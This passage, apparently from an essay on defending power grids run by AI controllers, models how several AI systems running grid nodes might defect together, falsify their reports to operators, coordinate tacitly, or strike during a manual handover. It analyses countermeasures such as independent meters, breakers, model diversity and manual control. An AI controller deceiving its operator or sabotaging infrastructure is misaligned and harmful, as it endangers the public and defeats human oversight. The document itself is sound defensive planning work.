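| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 73% |
| 70% | 90% |

The controller should therefore act only if it thinks each of the others is about as likely as not to act. If they all expect the others to wait, they all wait, even if they would all prefer a joint attack. A little doubt can be enough to make them wait. Suppose each controller has a 60 per cent chance of noticing the event and, if it notices, a 70 per cent chance of acting. Each then has a 42 per cent chance of acting, and the attack has about a 31 per cent chance of succeeding, which is too low to justify acting.

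The controllers also cannot practise. If they chose a common event as their signal, such as a hot afternoon, some would probably act on the wrong occasion and reveal themselves. A rare event would avoid this, but would give them no experience of how the others respond.

This argument's weak point is its assumption that the others decide independently. If a controller were certain that nine copies would do whatever it did, it would have no reason to fear acting alone. How far a real controller could trust its copies to do the same is unknown. Telling models about their partner has only a small effect, which suggests that current models make little use of this reasoning. On present evidence, a large group seems more likely to defect because of a shared mistake than because of a plan.

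If all ten controllers misread the same event, they could fail within the same minute without having to trust each other, agree on a signal or risk acting first. They would also have no reason to resist correction, so a new set-point or a repaired sensor might be enough to correct them. Controllers that had deliberately waited for a chance to defect would probably ignore the new set-point.

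## The interdiction model rewritten for embedded attackers

No published paper appears to present a complete interdiction model in which AI systems already run the nodes, can falsify their reports, and face an operator who doesn't know which of them have become attackers. But most of the parts exist in separate fields, and the model below combines them.

*A Trilevel Model for Segmentation of the Power Transmission Grid Cyber Network* (Arguello, Johnson and Gearhart, 2021) comes closest to an interdiction model for embedded attackers. The defender divides a grid's control network into compartments, and each relay, which can disconnect lines, generators or customers, belongs to exactly one. The attacker enters at the regional control level and works down towards the relays, using one unit of budget for each compartment. In one example, reaching both relays at a substation takes three units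 before the defender divides the network and five afterwards. The best division reduced the power lost in the worst attack by 31 per cent on a test grid with nine buses and by 56 per cent on one with 30.

The defender in their model mainly decides which controller commands which equipment, and this is also the main decision against embedded attackers. The rest of their model is traditional. The attacker has to break in and has a budget, a captured relay can only disconnect equipment, and the operator sees the damage and does whatever is best for customers.

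### The defender's plan

In the rewritten model, the defender's plan, w, assigns each node to an AI model or to human staff and sets where independent sensors and breakers go. The dispatch software counts as a node too, because an AI system that runs it can falsify every reading and order that passes through it.

The plan could also give each node a backup controller. *MORPH* (2019) says that computer networks often assign each switch one primary controller and a backup that takes over if the primary fails. This works well when the primary crashes, because a crashed controller goes silent. A malicious controller may look healthy, so a backup protects against it only if the operator has an independent way to detect the problem and transfer control.

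### Which nodes could defect together

A family of defecting sets, F(w), replaces the attack budget. Each set is a group of nodes whose controllers might turn against the operator at the same time. If the planner believes that at most one AI model will defect, the family has one set for each model, containing every node that model runs. If the planner thinks two models from the same company might defect together, the family also includes a set for the pair. The planner limits the attack by moving nodes from one model to another, which changes the sets.

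Cryptographers have used such lists, which they call adversary structures, since the 1990s. *Multiparty computation unconditionally secure against Q^2 adversary structures* defines an adversary structure as a collection of groups of participants in which every subset of a listed group is also listed. A limit of "at most t cheaters" is the special case that lists every group of up to t participants, and the old attack budget is a special case in the same way. An interdiction model only needs the largest groups, those not contained in another listed group, because an attacker that controls a node can always leave it working normally.

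The limits on agreement between controllers also apply to such lists. Earlier, agreement without signatures despite f traitors required at least 3f + 1 parties. *Asymmetric Distributed Trust* (2019) explains that with a list, no three of its sets may together contain every party. Suppose that any one AI model may defect in the four-source example. If three models run the four controllers, their three sets include all four controllers and the condition fails. It holds if each controller runs a different model.

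In optimisation, the same idea is called bulk-robustness. Adjiashvili, Stiller and Zenklusen introduced it for failures that no single number describes well, and *Non-Uniform Robust Network Design in Planar Graphs* (2015) applies it to networks. The planner lists sets of components, of any size, that might fail together, and looks for the cheapest design that survives the failure of any one set. *Robust Assignments with Vulnerable Nodes* (2017) describes it as a game in which an adversary announces a list of sets of machines, the planner assigns the jobs, and the adversary then sabotages one of the sets.

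### Commands, reports and the operator's rule

The attacker chooses a set S from the family, a command for each node in it, and the reports those nodes will send. As in Shelar and Amin's game, the commands must be physically possible, so battery D can draw 20 megawatts but not 30. The attacker cannot alter the readings of independent sensors.

Let a stand for the commands, r for the reports, and o for everything the operator sees, which includes both the reports and the independent readings. The operator follows a policy, π, a rule that turns what the operator sees into orders. Orders to nodes in S have no effect, but independent breakers still obey. The full problem is

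> min over w in W and π in Π(w), max over S in F(w), a in A(S) and r in R(S), of f(w, S, a, π(o)).

W contains the plans within the defender's budget, and Π(w) contains the rules that use only the sensors and breakers in plan w. A(S) contains the commands possible for the set S, and R(S) contains the possible reports. In the four-source example, the loss f is unmet demand. On a larger grid, calculating f would require a power-flow model and a check on whether the remaining equipment can counteract the turned equipment.

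The family should also include the empty set, because the rule has to work on days when nobody attacks. An operator who disconnected every battery at the first unusual reading would be safe from compromised batteries but would often lose uncompromised ones.

### Why the operator has to decide first

In the original three-stage model, the operator sees the attack, x, and then chooses the best response, y. An operator with complete information could instead write down the best response to every possible attack in advance and lose nothing by it. The two approaches have the same value:

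> max over x, min over y, of f(x, y) = min over π, max over x, of f(x, π(x)).

An operator who cannot tell two attacks apart has to respond to both in the same way. This rules out every policy that treats them differently, and the best of a smaller collection of policies cannot be better than the best of the full collection. The guaranteed loss, meaning the most that the operator can lose under the chosen plan and rule, therefore either stays the same or rises. If the operator sees nothing at all, the only policies left give the same orders every time, and

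> min over y, max over x, of f(x, y) ≥ max over x, min over y, of f(x, y).

On the left, the operator must use the same response against every attack, while on the right, the operator can choose a different response for each one.

The difference can be large. *On the power of randomization in network interdiction* (Bertsimas, Nasrabadi and Orlin, 2013) studies an operator who sends goods through a network while an attacker removes links. One version of its example has 600 links that carry one unit each and one link that carries 900, all leading to a halfway point. Three links of unlimited capacity lead from there to the destination, and the attacker can remove any two links.

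If the operator sees the attack first, the attacker's best choice is to remove the 900-unit link and one small link, and 599 units get through. If the operator instead has to set the flow on each link beforehand and can only reduce it later, the best plan sends 500 units along each of the last three links. The attacker removes two of them, and 500 units get through. In some other networks, seeing the attack first almost triples the flow when the attacker removes two links. When the attacker removes T links, it multiplies the flow by at most T + 1.

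Keeping the plan secret would not solve the problem. Bertsimas and colleagues proved that an attacker who cannot see the plan but chooses links at random with the right probabilities can reduce the average flow as much as an attacker who has read it.

In the four-source example, suppose one AI model runs A and C, another runs B and D, and the operator has no independent meter. The turned nodes report normal output, so the operator keeps to the usual schedule of 50 megawatts from A, 40 from B, 10 from C and none from D. If A and C defect, the town loses 60 megawatts. If B and D defect, it also loses 60, with 40 from B and 20 because D starts charging. No other fixed schedule guarantees a smaller loss, because the scheduled outputs must total 100 and the battery can draw 20, so the losses from the two attacks always total 120.

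With an independent meter on the town's total supply, the operator can raise every source that is below its limit for as long as the meter shows a shortage. If A and C defect, D rises to 20 and the town is 40 megawatts short. If B and D defect, C rises to 30 and the town is again 40 megawatts short. Orders to the turned sources have no effect. An operator who knew which model had defected could not do better in either case, so one trustworthy meter eliminates the entire loss caused by the lack of information.

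The choice of what to measure can itself be part of the optimisation. Vayanos, Georghiou and Yu (2020), in *Robust Optimization with Decision-Dependent Information Discovery*, let a planner decide in advance which unknown quantities to observe. The response must then be the same in any two situations where the observed quantities are the same. They proved that this is equivalent to a game with four moves:

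> min over the plan, max over what happens, min over the response, max over everything the planner did not observe.

On a grid, the last move is the worst attack that fits the independent readings. The paper's examples include choosing research projects and learning policy-makers' preferences on kidney allocation, and its proof does not cover the grid problem exactly. The proof assumes that every observation is accurate and that the plan does not change the set of possible events. A cautious planner could meet the first condition by ignoring any report that passes through an AI controller, though this discards some information. The second condition fails because the defender's plan determines which nodes can defect together. The argument that less information cannot reduce the guaranteed loss does not depend on either condition.

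### Dividing the four sources

Suppose the town uses two AI models, one of which may defect, and the operator has the independent meter. The table gives the worst loss, in megawatts, for each of the seven ways to divide the sources.

| Division | If turned sources can only stop | If D can also charge |
|---|---|---|
| A, D and B, C | 30 | 50 |
| A, C and B, D | 40 | 40 |
| A, B and C, D | 50 | 50 |
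| A and B, C, D | 50 | 70 |
| B and A, C, D | 60 | 80 |
| C and A, B, D | 70 | 90 |
| D and A, B, C | 80 | 80 |

A planner using an older interdiction model would pair the largest source with the smallest, so that each AI model controls 70 megawatts. This limits the loss to 30 megawatts if the AI models can only shut sources down. But if D can also charge, the AI model that runs A and D can do as much harm as one with 90 megawatts of ordinary generation, and the town loses 50 megawatts. The best division then pairs A with C and B with D, which reduces the loss to 40 megawatts.

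An independent breaker on D makes the first division best again, even though the operator cannot see which model has defected. If B and C defect, A and D can still supply 70 megawatts between them at full output, so the shortage cannot exceed 30. The operator can therefore make it a rule to open D's breaker whenever more than 30 megawatts are still missing after ordering every source to full output. If A and D defect and cause a shortage of 50, the breaker opens and the shortage falls to 30. The attacker could keep the breaker closed by letting A supply some power, but then the shortage would be no more than 30 anyway.

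Adding more AI models reduces the loss further. A single model running everything can deprive the town of all 100 megawatts. With three, the worst loss is 30, provided that the same model runs C and either B or D. With four, it is 10, which is what the town loses when A fails alone. In this example, a breaker helps about as much as an extra AI model. With three models, one of which runs both C and D, a breaker that opens when more than 10 megawatts are missing reduces the worst loss from 30 to 10.

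A careless division can lose most of the benefit. If the town assigned each source to one of two AI models by tossing a coin, the worst loss would average 70 megawatts, compared with 40 for the best division.

Newell, Obenshain and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing Network Resiliency by Optimally Assigning Diverse Variants to Routing Nodes*, found the same problem in computer networks. They gave each routing node one of a few variants, such as different operating systems, and assumed that an attacker who can break one node can break every node with the same variant. Random assignment, which they had expected to work well, often did worse on a realistic network than using the best single variant everywhere, and occasionally worse than using the worst one.

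One of their small examples shows why. Three clients communicate through routers that use either a red variant, with a 10 per cent chance of compromise, or a blue one, with a 15 per cent chance. In a poor arrangement, losing either variant leaves only one of the three pairs of clients connected, and on average 83.8 per cent of pairs stay connected. Using red routers everywhere would raise the average to 90 per cent. A better arrangement of both variants keeps all three pairs connected when only blue fails and two when only red fails, for an average of 95.7 per cent.

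Newell and colleagues maximised an average and assumed that variants fail independently. The interdiction model instead takes the worst case over a list of sets, so a planner who doubts that the AI models are independent can add combinations of them to the list.

### If every node may defect

If the family of defecting sets includes one that contains all the nodes, the loss is 100 megawatts under every division in the table, so the result doesn't help a planner choose between divisions. The planner can instead vary the family, as analysts varied the attack budget.

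The next table gives the worst loss in megawatts under the best division, as more AI models defect together. The assumptions are again that D can charge, that the town's supply has an independent meter, and that D has no independent breaker.

| AI models in use | One defects | Two defect | Three defect | Four defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 40 | 100 | – | – |
| 3 | 30 | 80 | 100 | – |
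| 4 | 10 | 50 | 90 | 100 |

Diversity looks very effective in the first column, but its benefit shrinks quickly if AI models defect together. Two defectors among four models can do more damage than one defector among two. Given the evidence that different companies' models share many errors and training methods, a planner should not rely on the first column alone.

Manual control is more dependable. If people run A and B while one AI model runs C and D, the worst loss is 30 megawatts, the same as when one of three AI models defects. The loss doesn't rise if more AI models defect, because A and B can always supply 90 megawatts and D can draw at most 20. If separate AI models run C and D, a single defection causes no shortage. In this town, manual control of A and B would also be fairly easy, since both run at full output on a normal day. The AI models would handle the two sources that need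 frequent adjustment.

The sweep shows which decisions depend on the number of simultaneous defections the planner assumes, though it does not determine what that number should be. Keeping A and B manual limits the loss to 30 megawatts whatever the planner believes about the AI models, but adding a second AI model is justified only if the planner believes the two will not defect together.

### Computing an answer

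A person can solve the four-source example by hand, but a real network has far more possible plans. If each of 100 nodes can go to one of two AI models or to human staff, there are 3^100 assignments, a 48-digit number. Newell and colleagues proved that their version of the assignment problem is NP-hard even with two variants, so no known method solves every large case quickly. They still found the best assignment for medium-sized networks, and a faster approximate method came fairly close on larger ones.

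The operator's rule also makes the model harder to solve, because the duality technique that made older interdiction models solvable relied on the operator moving last with full knowledge of the attack. Even simpler problems become hard when the operator has to plan ahead. *An Iterative Security Game for Computing Robust and Adaptive Network Flows* (2019) considers an operator who sets the flow through a network before the attack and adjusts it afterwards, and proves that finding the best initial flow is strongly NP-hard.

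*On the complexity of sabotage games for network security* (Raju, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2023) studies a game in which a traveller tries to cross a network while a saboteur moves around it disabling nodes. An operator trying to maintain a service is in the traveller's position. The table shows how the difficulty of finding a winning strategy for the traveller depends on what each side can do and see.

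| Nodes the saboteur can disable | Disabled nodes the traveller can see | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed number | All | Polynomial time |
| A fixed number | None | PSPACE-complete |
| A fixed number | Only nearby ones | EXPTIME-complete |
| Any number | All, none or nearby ones | PSPACE-complete |

In the polynomial case, computing time grows manageably with the size of the network. For PSPACE-complete problems, every known method can take exponentially longer as the network grows, and for EXPTIME-complete problems, exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case. The traditional interdiction model resembles the easy case in the first row, with a limited attacker and an operator who sees everything. Embedded attackers may remove both advantages. Partial sight is harder to handle than no sight, probably because the traveller's best move with partial sight depends on everything learned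 so far.

Who wins can also depend on whether the defender can see the damage. In one of their examples, a message has to cross an internet provider's network in which an intruder can disable one router. The message can always get through if the sender can see which router is down, but no strategy guarantees delivery if the sender can't.

The saboteur's strategy is easier to compute than the traveller's. In tests on random networks where the saboteur could disable two nodes, a laptop found the saboteur's strategy in under a second. The search for a traveller's strategy ran out of time after ten minutes on a network with only 20 locations. An embedded attacker might find a damaging plan long before the operator finds a good rule.

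These results describe the worst cases of related games and don't prove that the rewritten model is equally hard on real grids. Some recent work is more encouraging. Kundu, Nandi and Saurabh (2026), in *When Elements Fail*, looked for the cheapest set of components that still does its job after any failure on a list, such as a set of links that keeps a network connected. They found algorithms that are practical when the list is short and the job needs few components. If a planner knows only that each failure involves few components, comparable algorithms probably don't exist, even when each failure involves just two.

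This distinction is a reason to specify which sets of nodes can defect together, rather than setting a budget for how many can defect. If any ten of 100 nodes could fail together, there would be about 17 trillion possible sets. If five AI models run the same 100 nodes and any one of them may defect, there are only five sets, or 15 if up to two may defect. However, Kundu and colleagues were choosing components to buy, and their problem has no operator who adjusts the output of the remaining components.

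A planner can also simplify the rule by preparing a small number of plans in advance and choosing the best one after the observations arrive, as Vayanos and colleagues suggest. Their example is an emergency service that surveys a disaster area by helicopter and then sends out teams, which can train for only a few plans. The simpler rule may be somewhat worse than the best possible one, but control-room staff could learn it and carry it out under pressure.

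Each new assumption still requires another calculation. *Vulnerability-Based Optimal Grid Defense Strategies for Enhancing Cyber-Physical Energy System Resilience* (2025) notes that analysts must rerun a three-stage grid model whenever demand, the attack budget or the protection budget changes, and that a more exact power-flow model makes each run harder. Testing many possible sets of defecting AI systems would add many more runs.

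### After the first attack

The model covers a single attack, but an AI system could strike again, and others could respond to the first strike. Suppose one AI model runs A and C and another runs B and D. When A and C defect, the town is 40 megawatts short. The utility's staff need six hours to take over both generators by hand. If B and D also defect during those hours, the town loses all 100 megawatts, but if they wait until people are running A and C, they can cause a shortage of only 40.

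The second AI model would therefore do the most harm by attacking during the handover, and the first attack would be an obvious signal to it. A planner can represent this by adding both AI models to the list as a single set, at least during the handover. The utility also has a reason to practise taking over quickly and to supervise B and D more closely as soon as A and C misbehave.

*Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) models repeated play directly, with an attacker and a defending controller making a series of moves at each node of a computer network. The controller can wait or recover the node, which returns it to a healthy state but carries a penalty. The attacker sees everything, while the controller has only partial information and keeps updating its estimate of whether an intruder is present.

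A grid operator could use the same approach to decide when to take a node away from an AI model. Recovery would then mean giving the node to a different controller rather than reinstalling the same one. Combining many such decisions with power flows and a family of defecting sets would be hard, though, so a planner might do better to solve the one-attack model for several starting conditions, such as a day when A is already out of service.

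### Checking the model without past cases

No AI system is known to have attacked a grid it was running, so nobody can compare the model's predictions with past attacks. Earlier interdiction models had a similar problem, since few terrorists had attacked power grids. Alderson and colleagues answered that researchers should describe how the network operates using models the industry already uses and has tested, such as standard power-flow software. They criticised researchers who relied on abstract substitutes, which "might be useful, but we do not know."

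The same answer covers about half of the rewritten model. An engineer can calculate what happens when A stops and D charges without knowing why they did so. A utility can also test some of this directly. In a drill, it could treat every node run by one AI model as lost, see whether the operators find the shortage using only independent meters, and time how long staff take to open the breakers. It could also check that D's controller has no way to close D's breaker.

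Drills cannot validate the family of defecting sets, because they show what would happen if certain nodes defected but not whether those nodes would defect together. Experiments on shared errors and tacit coordination offer some guidance, but they tested AI models on exam questions and simple games. Research on defending computer networks does not answer the question either. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) trains an AI system to contain intruders already inside a company's network, but its attackers follow fixed scripts, and it leaves out attacks on the defending AI system itself.

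A planner should therefore give more weight to conclusions that hold for many different families, such as the loss with A and B under manual control. The advice to pair A with C is less reliable because it assumes that there are exactly two AI models, that only one of them defects, and that D has no independent breaker.

### The cost of diversity and manual control

Using several AI models costs money because the utility has to test each one, train staff to supervise it and keep up with its updates. Newell and colleagues considered only a few operating systems because each one takes extra work to manage. The supply of suitable models is also limited. ARI (2026), a US policy group, notes that only a handful of providers build the foundation models that other AI products are built on. A utility could buy controllers from four vendors and later discover that three of them use the same underlying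 model.

Adding AI models also raises the chance that at least one will defect. Suppose that each has a 10 per cent chance of defecting during some period, independently of the others. If one AI model runs all four sources, the expected loss is 10 megawatts. With two, the chance that at least one defects rises to 19 per cent, and the expected loss under the best division of the sources is 8.2 megawatts. The second AI model therefore cuts the worst loss from a single defection by 60 per cent but the expected loss by only 18 per cent. If the two always defected together, adding the second would reduce neither loss.

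It is also unclear how much software diversity protects a whole network. *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Dynamic Network Diversity* (2021) found no systematic understanding of this. The cost can be handled by including it in the optimisation. *Evaluating the Security and Economic Effects of Moving Target Defense Techniques* (2020) does this for cloud computers, choosing backup operating systems to maximise the expected benefit after costs, with a penalty when neighbouring machines use the same system. A grid planner could similarly add the annual cost of each plan to f, but would then have to put a price on a megawatt of lost supply.

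Manual control needs staff who know the equipment and can reach it, and it gives up some of the speed and efficiency that made AI attractive. But it is possible, at least at small sites. The World Economic Forum (2026) describes an attack in which intruders locked staff at several water facilities out of their control systems. The water authorities took the systems offline and ran the facilities by hand.

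Some nodes also take more work to run by hand than others. In the town, keeping A manual while one AI model runs the other three sources reduces the worst loss from 100 megawatts to 70. Keeping B manual too reduces it to 30, and adding C reduces it to 0, because A, B and C can supply the town even while D charges. But C's output changes whenever demand does, so running it by hand would take much more work than running A or B. A town that could tolerate a rare shortage of 30 megawatts might reasonably leave C to the AI model.
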